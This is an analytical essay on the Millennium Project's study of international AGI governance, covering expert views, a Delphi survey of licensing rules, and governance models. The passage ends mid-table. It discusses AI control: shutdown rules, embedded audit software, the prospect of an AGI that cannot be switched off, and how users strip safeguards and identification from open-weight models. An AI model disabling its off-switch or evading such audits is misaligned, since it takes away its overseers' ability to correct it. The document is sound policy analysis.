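# The Millennium Project's study of international governance for the transition to AGI

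## What the study meant by AGI, and why it wanted rules before AGI exists

The Millennium Project is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that connects futurists around the world through local groups called nodes, of which it had 71 according to Mindplex's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI, warns report* (2023). Since late 2022, its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, has led a study of how countries should jointly manage the transition from present-day AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can take on unfamiliar problems as well as a person can. Governments and international bodies had by then written many principles for AI, but Glenn complained that nearly all of them dealt with narrow AI rather than AGI.

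The study began with an unsolicited grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and a contract for Glenn to write a paper for the European Commission. Di Berardo (2022) announced both in *First steps for Artificial General Intelligence governance study have begun*. The contract led to Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (2023), which contains most of the study's reasoning. The Dubai Future Foundation then joined the Future of Life Institute in paying for Phase 1, which collected the views of 55 AI leaders to identify the issues. For Phase 2, in the last weeks of 2023, a larger and more mixed international panel rated possible rules and models of global governance in an online survey. Phase 3 consists of five scenarios to 2035, which the Millennium Project published in August 2026.

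### Narrow, general and super

Throughout, the study divides AI into three kinds, using definitions from its Phase 1 report, The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The report defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously", and that devises new strategies for difficult, unfamiliar problems about as well as people could, or better. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) "exists today and has more narrow purposes". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is "AGI that has become independent of humans". It develops its own purposes, goals and strategies "without human understanding, awareness, or control", and its intelligence and reach keep growing beyond those of humanity as a whole.

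AGI differs from ANI in its breadth and autonomy, and from ASI in who sets its goals. In the Commission paper, Glenn says humans set an AGI's goals, even if it has become much smarter than they are. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the report of Phase 2, gives examples of what an AGI could do when given an objective: query data sources, telephone people, and rewrite its own code to gain whatever abilities the objective required.

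The line between narrow AI and AGI was hard to draw from the start. In February 2023, Glenn conceded that there was a "gray area" between the two, which included ChatGPT and Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform 604 different tasks. A year later, in the Phase 2 report, the Millennium Project classified generative AI as narrow, along with programs that diagnose cancer or drive a car.

That classification is hard to defend for the AI systems of late 2026. They write most of their makers' code, and they work as agents, planning and carrying out the steps towards a goal that a user sets. "Narrow purposes" does not describe them. The Phase 2 example describes them fairly well, since an agent with the right tools can search a database, place a call, and write itself a program for a job it could not do before. The only remaining boundary is the phrase "edit its code", which is ambiguous. If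 the code is the software around a model, together with the programs that train its successor, then present systems edit it every day, though engineers direct and review the work. If the code is whatever gives the system its abilities, there is hardly any to edit, because a neural network's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and a model at work does not ordinarily retrain itself. There is a fair case that AGI already exists under the first reading, while under the second it is still in the future. The ambiguity matters because the category is supposed to decide who needs a licence.

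Glenn has since changed his terms. In June 2025, *Future of AGI* (Glenn 2025) still presented ANI as the tool that exists today and AGI as the next thing to manage. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn 2026), a May briefing for the association of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, splits AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence "in diverse cognitive tasks", and Glenn notes that by this standard "some say we have achieved AGI". Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. Glenn writes that it could come in two to five years and that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to ASI. A system's ability to edit its own code was part of the definition of AGI in 2023, but now marks the second stage. The earlier documents' call for rules "before AGI" therefore corresponds to "before mid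 AGI" in Glenn's current terms.

Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat and one of the 55 people the study consulted, told the Millennium Project in 2023, "I don't think the advent of AGI will be a single moment." He expected people to reach AGI "almost without noticing", because at every step they would revise what counted as merely smart AI.

### Twenty-two questions and fifty-five names

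Phase 1 began when a steering committee read articles, conference proceedings and online material and drew up 22 questions for experts. Three are about the origin of AGI and the paths to it, three about values and alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people actually want), eight about governance and regulation, and seven about control. In the last, the experts could name anything missing. Each expert chose which questions to answer, so the coverage is uneven. The Millennium Project printed 31 answers on how AGI might come about, but only six on the harm that governance could do and seven on how to enforce a convention.

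Some experts gave interviews, some wrote their answers, and for others the staff collected statements already online. The entry for Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, reads "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". In slides for a November planning meeting in Dubai, the Millennium Project (2023) counted about 25 people interviewed and another 30 "documented". In the press release for the final report, the Millennium Project (2026) described the material as drawn from "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers". The earlier count is the one to use, and it means that more than half of the 55, including some of the most famous, were not interviewed.

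The list of respondents includes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but no answer appears under his name. Two answers are attributed to ChatGPT, which is not on the list. Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, was both a member of the project team and one of the 55 respondents. Two others, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, came from the Future of Life Institute, which funded the study. According to the Phase 1 report, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that "next token prediction could surpass human intelligence", a technical claim about how language models work. In the press release for the report, The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), the wording is "the next advance could surpass human intelligence", which is a forecast.

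Phase 1 is best read as an anthology. It is a good source for the range of positions that serious people held in 2023 and their reasons, but it can't be used to estimate how many experts held each position.

### Four premises

The Millennium Project argues that work on international rules should start now because the way AGI starts out will shape any superintelligence that follows, AGI may be only about ten years away, treaties and agencies take years to build, and no country can govern AGI alone. The best objections to each premise come mostly from the study's own respondents.

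Glenn uses "initial conditions" to mean the values, limits and controls that an AGI starts with, such as an off-switch it cannot disable. The Commission paper says at the start that these conditions "will determine" whether ASI benefits humanity, and later that they "determine or at least influence" it. The reasoning is that ASI would most likely grow out of AGI, possibly almost at once and without anyone noticing, and that nobody could control it afterwards, so people must use any influence they have before it emerges.

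But ASI by definition sets its own goals, so it may not keep the ones it began with. Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist behind Wolfram Alpha, objected that initial conditions "are not sufficient for a model to predict with certainty". He appealed to what he calls computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. Glenn could answer that influencing a system requires less than predicting it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley gave a more demanding answer. He wanted proof that an AI's safety properties stay in place as it evolves. If such proofs were too difficult, he said, regulators should allow only designs that permit them, for instance systems that answer yes or no by sound logical inference. This restriction would preserve the premise, but it would forbid most of what AI companies were building.

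The timelines Glenn gives for AGI have shortened. The summary of the Commission paper says some experts expect AGI "within ten to twenty years", the Phase 1 report says it is possible in less than ten, and the Phase 2 report cites many experts who say three to five. Estimates among the 55 experts varied more widely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI possible "in just a few years, maybe within a decade". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had until recently assumed 20 to 50 years; he now said 20 or less, and would not rule out five. Russell expected at least a decade before the missing ideas emerged and perhaps another before they worked at scale, and "it could be considerably longer than that". He illustrated what was missing with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo looks 50 or 60 moves ahead, but a robot has to send its motors a command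 every millisecond, so looking that many steps ahead would cover only about 50 milliseconds. People plan at many levels of abstraction at once, and nobody knew how to make a machine do that.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed more about how to reach AGI than about when it would arrive. He said developers "should abandon generative and probabilistic models, contrastive methods and reinforcement learning", which covered nearly all the popular approaches at the time, and adopt his own architecture, in which a system learns a model of the world from observation and plans with it. By contrast, an anonymous respondent who had retired from work on existential risk at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, thought AGI could come from simply scaling up current methods, in as little as one to five years.

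The study's premise holds despite this disagreement, because it requires only a real chance that AGI arrives early. The retired OECD expert argued that, with so much at stake, it is more prudent to plan for the shorter timeline. Events since 2023 have also fit the short estimates better than the long ones. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a more cautious outside view, defines AGI as any system that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It describes AGI as plausibly arriving between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

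The premise about treaties creates a problem for the argument. Glenn estimates that it would take "ten, twenty, or more years" to create and ratify an AGI treaty and set up a system to govern it. He uses this estimate to answer people who fear that early rules would stifle the technology: "This concern over-rates how fast international management can be created." Developers would have a decade or more before anyone could enforce the rules. That is an effective reply, but it conflicts with Glenn's insistence in the same paper that governance must be in place before AGI exists, because afterwards AGI would evolve too fast for regulators to catch up. Even ten years from the Commission paper is 2033, which is later than the study's own estimates for AGI. The Phase 2 report's estimate of three to five years gives 2027 to 2029, and the 2026 briefing's estimate of two to five years gives 2028 to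 2031.

Glenn partly concedes this. He wants governance that can keep pace with AGI, is enforceable everywhere and exists before AGI does. He admits that each requirement seems unfeasible and that "taken together, it seems impossible", but replies that people once thought the same of sailing round the globe, flight and landing on the Moon. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't address how long the work would take. The retired OECD expert more usefully suggested proceeding in stages, starting with rules in the United States, then an agreement between the United States and China, then adding other countries as they become able to build advanced AI. The early stages could take less than ten years.

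Another concern is what early rules could sensibly contain. Francesca Rossi, who led AI ethics at IBM, preferred to work on the values of current systems and proceed step by step. She was "not sure that anybody's able to understand" what the long-term issues will be. A convention written in 2023 based on the idea of machines that edit their own code would already need interpreting.

Glenn argues that national rules are not enough, because if even one country lets developers ignore the initial conditions, a destructive ASI could begin there. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists financial stability, the integrity of information and strategic deterrence among the things that one actor's AGI could upset for everybody. One objection is that very few countries can build such systems, so rules in those few might be enough. The strength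 of that objection depends on how AGI is achieved, a technical question that the retired OECD expert identified. If AGI requires an enormous increase in computing power, governments need to watch only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers, and a handful of national laws would be largely effective for a while. If better algorithms or clever combinations of existing models are enough, governments must police a very large number of people in many countries, and even a universal treaty might fail.

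### Where the experts disagreed

People who agree on these premises could still disagree about whether anyone can make an AGI safe, and the answers the Millennium Project collected seem to differ even on what the problem is. Altman said that "it's almost impossible to keep AI aligned as it becomes super intelligent", and saw no way forward except to release weaker systems, learn from them, and repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on alignment for ten years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before giving up, and said, "We don't know how to do it. We should stop." Ben Goertzel, who runs the decentralised AI network SingularityNET, considered the theoretical problem already solved, because a chatbot asked what a benevolent person would do nearly always gets it right. He thought the remaining problem was "the misalignment of human institutions with the good of humanity".

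The natural reply to Goertzel is Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence will know exactly what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to care. Russell avoided the dispute by aiming for less than perfect alignment, which he called "both infeasible and unnecessary". He argued that an AI that remains uncertain about what people prefer has reason to ask permission before doing anything harmful and to let them switch it off. LeCun thought societies already had practice in giving goals to entities more powerful than any individual: "Today, it's called corporate law." Yudkowsky answered that AGIs would act faster than companies or their regulators, coordinate better than companies ever have when conspiring, and be smarter in a way that makes the comparison invalid.

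Two of the questions were about how rivals could cooperate in the middle of a race. Russell thought everyone had to understand that there is "no benefit to winning the race" unless safety is assured worldwide. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that the superpowers signed nuclear treaties at the height of the Cold War, and expected China to negotiate because its government, too, fears losing control. Irakli Beridze, who headed a UN centre on AI and crime, wanted verification that all sides trusted and negotiations under the UN that included the companies, as those for the Chemical Weapons Convention had included the chemical industry. But an anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science said, "No true serious global cooperation is possible", and Goertzel predicted that governments "would sign the treaties and just not obey them".

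Much of this depends on what those racing to build AGI believe. If each side thinks an unsafe AGI would destroy the winner too, restraint is in its own interest and a treaty only has to provide reassurance. But Russell's point won't persuade sides that think they can control what they build. This is presumably why the retired OECD expert put a shared and trusted body of evidence about the risk first in a list of ten measures.

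Only a few respondents discussed the harm that governance itself might do. The Russian academician suspected that global rules would quietly preserve the lead of whoever was ahead. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, thought current efforts would do more harm than good, and cited Europe's data protection law as an example. Goertzel expected large corporations to capture the regulations and use them to shut out everyone else, while intelligence agencies ignored them. Even the retired OECD expert, the strongest advocate of control among the 55, thought the greatest danger was that someone would take over a powerful global regime for other ends. The expert also counted delays among the harms, including delays to medical advances that might save hundreds of millions of lives, but still judged a worldwide surveillance dictatorship "arguably preferable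 to extinction". That conclusion holds only for readers who share the expert's estimate of the risk of extinction, and several of the 55 plainly did not.

Most of the seven answers on enforcement propose familiar measures. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute suggested inspections, fines and sanctions, and a respondent at a Chinese institute of international relations looked to Interpol and international criminal law. Among the exceptions, Karl Schroeder, a science fiction author, thought software could not be controlled and would have required all AI hardware to contain a chip with unalterable instructions. The retired OECD expert would include "the right to invade a country and replace its leadership if necessary", and Goertzel said that controlling AGI worldwide would take "global 1984-style fascist enforcement". They roughly agree about what full control would require, but the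 OECD expert accepts it, while Goertzel takes it as proof that the project is hopeless. In its August 2023 press release, the Millennium Project listed among the report's key findings that governance might need extraordinary enforcement powers, potentially including military capabilities. Among the published answers, only one anonymous respondent explicitly argues for giving a global AGI regime such capabilities.

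## The proposed system of national licences and UN certification

For the Phase 2 survey, the Millennium Project turned the 55 AI leaders' answers into 41 possible rules for AGI. Most of the rules belong to a single licensing system. A company with an AGI would need a licence from its own government. A UN AGI Agency, which would have to be created, would check that the government's licensing procedure met agreed requirements.

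### How a Real-Time Delphi works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to gather expert opinion, at first on sensitive military questions. The experts fill in a questionnaire without knowing who the others are. After each round, the organisers show them a summary of the group's answers, and the experts may change their own in the next round. Anonymity prevents a confident or famous member from dominating, as easily happens in a meeting. The drawback is that the process is slow. Quirke, Healy and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set*, note that a round can last three weeks and that participants may lose interest while they wait.

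Ted Gordon, a futurist at the Millennium Project, removed the rounds from the Delphi method. *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) describes one of the first applications of this Real-Time Delphi, a set of energy scenarios. The questionnaire stays online until a deadline. The Millennium Project explains that the results update as answers arrive, and participants can return whenever they like, compare their answers with the group's, and revise them. But participants no longer all react to the same information. Someone who answers on the first day sees almost nothing from the others, and those early answers may sway everyone who comes later.

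A medical trial gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. In *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to one of the two methods. Participants rated 92 possible outcomes to measure in trials of treatments for a brain condition in newborns. In the Real-Time version 83% finished, against 54% in the three-round version, and the two groups prioritised 26 of the outcomes differently. Most Real-Time participants never changed a score, but among those who did, later recruits tended to end up closer to the group average. Quirke and colleagues had collected 17 people's answers before opening the survey to everyone else, so that newcomers would have a representative set of views to react to.

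The Millennium Project did not report any such precaution or how many people revised their ratings. Its results are safest to read as those of an online poll whose participants could see one another's comments.

### Who answered

The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to the Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The others apparently just wanted to see the proposals. Later descriptions don't make this distinction. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes "a large Real-Time Delphi survey of 335 people", and the Millennium Project writes on its current project page that 335 people assessed the rules. The publisher's page for the 2025 book in which the Millennium Project's Glenn reprinted the survey gives 47 countries instead of 65. The best count of respondents is 229, but fewer may have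 rated any one rule, since participants could skip questions. Between 179 and 190 people rated each of the survey's five governance models, but the Millennium Project gives no such counts for the 41 rules.

The project's local nodes recommended participants, but anyone could join because the public invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), included the access code. Somebody reposted it on a forum for the effective altruism movement as *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance real time*. Both versions describe AGI as an AI that finds novel strategies for novel problems, but the forum version adds that it "has agency and acts as if it were conscious". Neither mentions an AI editing its own code, which the study's definition includes. Participants may therefore have had rather different ideas of AGI.

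Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men and 24% women. By region, 39% came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa, with 1% from elsewhere. About a fifth of the panel therefore came from Asia and Africa, where more than three quarters of humanity lives. These percentages probably include many people who signed in and answered nothing, because they correspond to whole numbers of people in a group of 306 but not in a group of 229, the number who answered.

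The participants included Stuart Russell and a few other AI specialists, one of them a researcher from Peking University's Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some were officials, including people from Honduras's security ministry, the US Department of Defense and the city of Monterrey. Futurists, consultants and academics from other fields were far more numerous. Four participants worked at the Finland Futures Research Centre, five at LKS, a Basque consultancy, and one at the planetarium in Pamplona. Two were science fiction authors. Glenn and Gordon also took part. *AGI Background*, a Millennium Project briefing sheet, lists about twenty of the participants, including Glenn, as board or planning committee members. The group's votes are reasonable evidence of whether a rule sounds desirable to informed people around the world, but much weaker evidence of whether engineers could make it work.

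### One developer's path to a licence

The Millennium Project published the rules as lists rather than as a procedure, but they fit together well enough to follow an imaginary company that has built a civilian AGI through them. The percentages are the share of respondents who gave a rule a top rating of 9 or 10.

The company first proves that its system is safe (57%). A participant who thought this essential still objected that "'safety' is too vague at present", and suggested starting with a few red lines, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on bioweapons, and requiring formal proof that the system won't cross them. In its briefing sheet, the Millennium Project proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, prepare simulations to test an AGI before licensing. This is easier than a proof, but simulations can only reveal failures in situations that somebody thought to simulate.

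The company must also prove alignment with international principles, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD (50%). One participant pointed out that people cannot prove this even about each other. Auditors would also check the training material for bias and for "shared human values" (49%). Participants replied that a dataset may contain trillions of tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns, that companies would resist showing it to anyone, and that values differ between cultures. One suggested checking the system's output instead, which seems better because the output is what reaches the public.

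An independent auditor examines all this, and if the audit goes well, the government grants the licence. Participants worried about who the auditor would be. One asked about continuous audits, "What organization is a truly impartial judge?" The question also applies to the initial audit.

The UN AGI Agency would examine each country's licensing procedure and certify it if it met the agreed requirements. But the wording is inconsistent, because the rule on proving safety refers to "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that UN officials would review each case. Certifying only procedures would require a much smaller agency than reviewing each case, but the agency would depend on national auditors, whose government might badly want its own company to succeed. One proposed safeguard would give the agency random access to AGI code (40%). A participant expected some countries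 to refuse this access, and preferred that national agencies inspect the code and report to the UN.

### After the licence

Once the AGI is running, software inside it audits it continuously. The survey included several versions of this idea. Audit software that pauses the AGI when it does something unexpected received 55%, and national licensing procedures with continuous audit systems received 44%. UN governance software inside every AGI, updated like an antivirus program, received 33%, and software connecting all AGIs and national governance systems for real-time auditing received 29%. Support seems to fall as control moves from the machine to distant authorities, though differences in wording may explain part of the drop. Participants objected that embedded software does little about people who ignore the law, and that real-time monitoring would be very difficult in a democracy.

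Under the proposed rule, the company's customers keep logs of their use so that investigators can reconstruct a decision afterwards (33%). A supporter compared the logs to flight recorders, which made the causes of air crashes much easier to find. Another participant called them "an open door for privacy violations", and a third asked which organisation would receive all the data. The rule does not specify whether the logs stay with the user until an accident or go to the government every day, which would be far more intrusive.

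Authorised third parties may inspect without warning (47%). If the AGI breaks its operating rules, people can turn it off, and it also shuts down automatically (70%). Several participants warned that shutdown could itself do harm, for instance in a hospital that relied on the system, and that an attacker might trigger it. One suggested switching off individual modules instead. The rule that forbids an AGI to operate its own power switch (66%) also conflicts with the one that requires proof that it will shut down automatically after a violation (65%). The executive summary avoids this conflict, perhaps deliberately, by allowing an AGI to use its switch under "some predetermined procedure".

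For serious repeat offenders, the authorities could intercept chip deliveries and restrict electricity (38%). One participant thought this lay outside the UN's current charter and would require a large expansion of international policing. Another expected a black market in chips. No rule covers a first or second offence. Inspectors check whether the company is complying with its licence, but none of the 41 rules provides for the obvious penalty of revoking it.

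The licences and certification would apply only to nonmilitary systems. Yet 66% of participants gave a top rating to the ability to deter "dangerous AGI arms races", and an agency would probably need authority over armed forces to do that. One participant called this combination a contradiction. Another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, in which case the licensing system would not cover its first developers.

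### What the panel rated highly

| Proposed rule | Top ratings |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the human off-switch | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| An AGI must bar unauthorised use and changes | 73% |
| Developers must prove safety before certification | 57% |
| AGI rules must be clearly separate from ANI rules | 49% |
| Third parties may make surprise inspections | 47% |
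| Countries license AGI | 39% |
| Users keep logs | 33% |
| Embedded software audits every AGI in real time | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from arms-control verification | 28% |

The panel supported rules about how an AGI behaves more strongly than institutions to enforce them. National licensing, on which the whole scheme depends, got little more than half the support of the off-switch rule. One participant rated a set of rules higher because they "apply strictly to the AGI" and so seemed more realistic. Only 49% of respondents gave a top rating to the idea that AGI needs rules of its own, which is awkward for the study because it started from that idea.

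A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that participants opposed an idea. One participant liked the idea of UN governance software but rated it 7 because it seemed unrealistic, and a 7 counts the same as a zero in the published percentages. High percentages may also overstate conviction, since someone rated monitoring for early signs of superintelligence 10 mainly to encourage discussion of it. Average scores, or the share of low ones, would have helped, but the Millennium Project published neither.

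Sixty percent of respondents gave a top rating to respecting Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. One participant objected that the laws are "a fictional plot device" whose inadequacy Asimov repeatedly made fun of. Many of the stories are indeed about robots that follow the laws and still go wrong. More respondents gave a top rating to Asimov's laws than to proof of safety, which is a reason to be cautious about the panel's technical judgement.

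The questions favoured a UN agency. Questions 1, 2, 4 and 5, which contain 28 of the 41 rules, ask what a UN AGI Agency or its certification should include. None asks whether the agency should exist. A participant who preferred trade blocs and military alliances for their greater leverage over research, or who wanted the agency to have no enforcement powers, could say so in a comment but could not vote for it. Later in the survey, 47% rated a governance model centred on such an agency as highly or very highly effective, which was the closest thing to a vote on the agency itself. The ratings of the rules can help somebody who has already decided to set up a UN agency choose its tasks, but they are poor evidence that the panel wanted one.

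The executive summary omits still more information. Its title uses the word "recommendations", although the text introduces the rules more cautiously as potential regulations to consider. It gives percentages for the governance models but not for the rules, so a reader can't tell that the panel liked some rules much better than others. The recommendations for developers include embedded real-time auditing, at 29%. Those for the UN begin with learning from arms-control verification, which had the lowest rating of all 41 rules. The summary omits the highest-rated rule, that an AGI must not disable the human off-switch. The nearest entry is the rule about an AGI's own power switch.

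Learning from arms control may still be good advice, whatever its rating. The rule names the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and comparing them is instructive because the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system. But this argument supports the rule on its merits, so the Millennium Project would have to present it as its own, without implying that the panel agreed.

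### A model that anyone can download

Nearly all the rules that apply after licensing require an operator who can be held responsible for the AGI. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers is such an operator, but an open-weight model has none, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter.

A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on the Kimi blog in October 2026, promising the weights by 4 November. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), they are now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on the day of its release Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. People can dispute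 whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is an AGI, but if open-weight developers stay this close, a downloadable equivalent of the first licensed AGI could follow within months.

If the scheme had covered this model, it would have worked as intended until the release. Moonshot was one company in one country with one model to audit, and the Chinese government could have refused the licence. After the release, hardly any of the scheme's controls would have worked on the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers lose the controls they have over a hosted model once a copy is downloaded, including the ability to monitor its use, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw it. Embedded audit software would not last long because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, users can easily disable safeguards outside the model.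 Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer identifies itself as AI, and they can change it without anyone's authorisation. Careful users might keep logs, but inspectors would have no list of where to find them.

The off-switch rule works a little better. It could hold for each copy separately, because each user can turn off their own copy and a well-behaved AGI would let them. But nobody can turn off all the copies. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would stop many casual users from getting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that this is a significant barrier, but concludes that no one can roll back the copies already in circulation and that developers can't make users install a fix.

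Control over hardware holds up best, despite its poor rating. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if they were heavily compressed to four bits each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users will therefore rent the model from companies with data centres, which governments could license and inspect. Governments would have to do this in many countries at once, and restricting American chips would not be enough, because Huawei already supports the model on its own chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes fingerprints that let investigators trace an altered model to its source, but these fingerprints are harder to preserve once the weights are public.

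The simplest repair would be to separate permission to run an AGI from permission to publish its weights. Before allowing publication, an auditor would have to consider what others could modify the model to do, as well as how it behaves when submitted. *MAIAM* goes further, arguing that developers should not release the weights of the most capable systems at all, but can still release those of less capable ones because open weights benefit research, privacy and competition. By contrast, one of the Millennium Project's participants insisted that AGI software "must be open code", and another thought open, decentralised models were best for safety and accountability.

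None of the 41 rules settles this. The closest is that the UN agency should be able to govern decentralised systems as well as those of governments and companies (47%), but it doesn't specify how. A participant raised the problem in 2023: "If private ownership of computing equipment is possible none of this can be enforced." That is an exaggeration for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since very few private individuals own a machine that could run it, but it would be about right for an equally capable model that could run on a laptop.

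## Five models of global governance and five scenarios to 2035

Most of the 41 rules presuppose a UN AGI Agency. The same survey later let participants rate how effective such an agency would be, compare it with four other models of global governance, and propose their own. Phase 3 then presented five narrative scenarios of how AGI governance might develop by 2035.

### From seven models to five

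An appendix to the Phase 1 report lists seven possible models, each with an objection. The Millennium Project took the list from Glenn's Commission paper, so it reflects Glenn's thinking more than that of the 55 experts. The list mentions bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. It also mentions ISO and IEEE, which set technical standards, the ITU, which is the UN's telecommunications agency, and WIPO, which is its agency for intellectual property.

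| Phase 1 model | Objection in Phase 1 | Fate in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO), with enforcement powers | Probably too static for AGI | Absent from the rated models |
| A panel like the IPCC, alongside treaties | Has not led to a governance system for climate change | Became one of the 41 rules (38%) |
| An online collective intelligence system showing audits and licences | No proof that information alone could govern AGI | Disappeared |
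| Coordinating committees, backed by national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Too many ways for developers to avoid the standards | Disappeared |
| UN, ISO or IEEE standards for audits and licences | Needs a treaty that all countries ratify | ISO and IEEE standards entered a rule on alignment (50%) |
| Functions split among the ITU, WTO and WIPO | Would not cover every AGI system | Became a rated model, with a UN AGI Agency in charge |
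| A decentralised, semi-autonomous TransInstitution | The hardest to establish | Became a rated model, with narrow AI systems to help |

The Millennium Project added three models: AGI that no one owns, internationally supervised chips, and a UN agency with two divisions. The Phase 2 report gives no reasons for these choices. The strangest omission is an agency like the IAEA, which several of the 55 had discussed. Russell thought something like it "would be a start". Hogenhout thought it could do some good but would be much harder to set up than the original. Atomic bombs already existed when countries created the IAEA, and making one takes rare materials and specialised equipment. AI researchers publish their methods, the hardware is widely available, and there is no clear line between acceptable and dangerous uses like the one between power stations and bombs. A vote on an IAEA for AGI would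 have shown whether the wider panel found such doubts convincing.

### How the five would work

In the top-rated model, a TransInstitution would govern AGI with the help of many narrow AI programs. TransInstitution is Glenn's term for a body that governments, businesses, academics and civil-society groups run jointly. Each program would carry out particular requirements and report continuously to the people in the TransInstitution and to national AGI agencies. For example, one might check that an AGI labels its output as artificial, while another looks for gaps in users' logs. One supporter expected the world to end up with this model or something much like it, but only after a lot of education for national and UN leaders.

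The main objection was that the people receiving the reports might not be able to keep up. A participant who liked the use of narrow AI wondered who could oversee millions of AGI developments and uses, and compared the job to one person running all the world's air traffic control. Another doubted that the programs could do more than track well-defined indicators, since recognising a breach of an ethical principle takes ethical judgement. The second problem makes the first worse, because programs without much judgement would pass every hard case to the overloaded humans, and they would hardly be narrow if they could decide those cases themselves.

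The UN-led model puts a UN AGI Agency in charge and leaves some functions to the ITU, the WTO and the UN Development Programme. The survey question doesn't specify which body does what, though presumably the WTO could make a certified licence a condition of trade. The best argument for this model was that the world's nations might trust it more than a multi-stakeholder body. Most critics complained about bureaucracy and politics, and one wrote, "All existing institutions are dangerously slow." As a partial remedy, a participant suggested agreeing in advance how to handle disagreements and setting deadlines for decisions. Another argued that international control had failed even for land mines, drugs, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, all of which inspectors can physically examine. That is too harsh on the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors had verified the destruction of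 all declared stockpiles by 2023, but AGI would be harder to inspect.

The decentralised model has no central regulator. AGI would emerge from the interactions of many organisations and developers, and nobody would own it, just as (according to the survey question) nobody owns the internet. The question's example is Goertzel's SingularityNET. Goertzel told the Millennium Project in Phase 1 that an AI in such a network can pay other AIs in cryptocurrency for the services it needs, and that the system includes competency ratings. He thought ownership of the AGIs would matter more than any regulation.

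A supporter in the survey argued that if large models are open, development is visible and people can respond quickly to harmful uses. One objection was "No ownership means no accountability." A more interesting one was that open AGIs might be trustworthy but individually powerless, while corporations and governments ran others with "colossal powers to act". The governance model doesn't address this second objection, because it describes how one kind of AGI might come about and doesn't prevent others from building another kind.

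Under the supervised-chip model, a treaty would place the most powerful AI chips, for both training and running models, in a limited number of computing centres under international supervision. All countries in the treaty would have equal rights of access. One participant compared limiting the resources needed for AGI to restricting uranium enrichment. In Phase 1, Tallinn had argued that a cap on the number of operations developers may use for a model would be easier to enforce than sophisticated criteria, because inspectors can measure and audit a number.

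The main objection was that too many parties would lose out under this model. Companies would give up profits, governments would hand their own systems to a third party, and the centres would become an attractive target for hackers. Several participants also worried about countries or people outside the treaty, who would be a greater concern if better algorithms made the special chips unnecessary. As long as those chips are needed, this model gives more physical control over developers than any of the others, which also makes it the least likely to be adopted.

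The last model is a UN agency with two divisions, one for AGI and the other for narrow AI and frontier models, the most advanced systems of the day. One participant thought this structure would suit two fields that overlap so much. Others expected the definitions to keep changing and the divisions to argue over new assignments. Today's AI agents would cause such a dispute immediately, because they are frontier models but already do much of what the study described as AGI.

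### How much the ranking means

The Millennium Project ranked the models by the percentage of participants who rated their effectiveness high or very high. It got 51% for the TransInstitution and 47% for the UN-led model by adding rounded percentages. The published counts give slightly lower figures for both.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Mean (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
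| TransInstitution with narrow AI | 90 of 179 (50.3%) | 54 | 35 | 3.43 |
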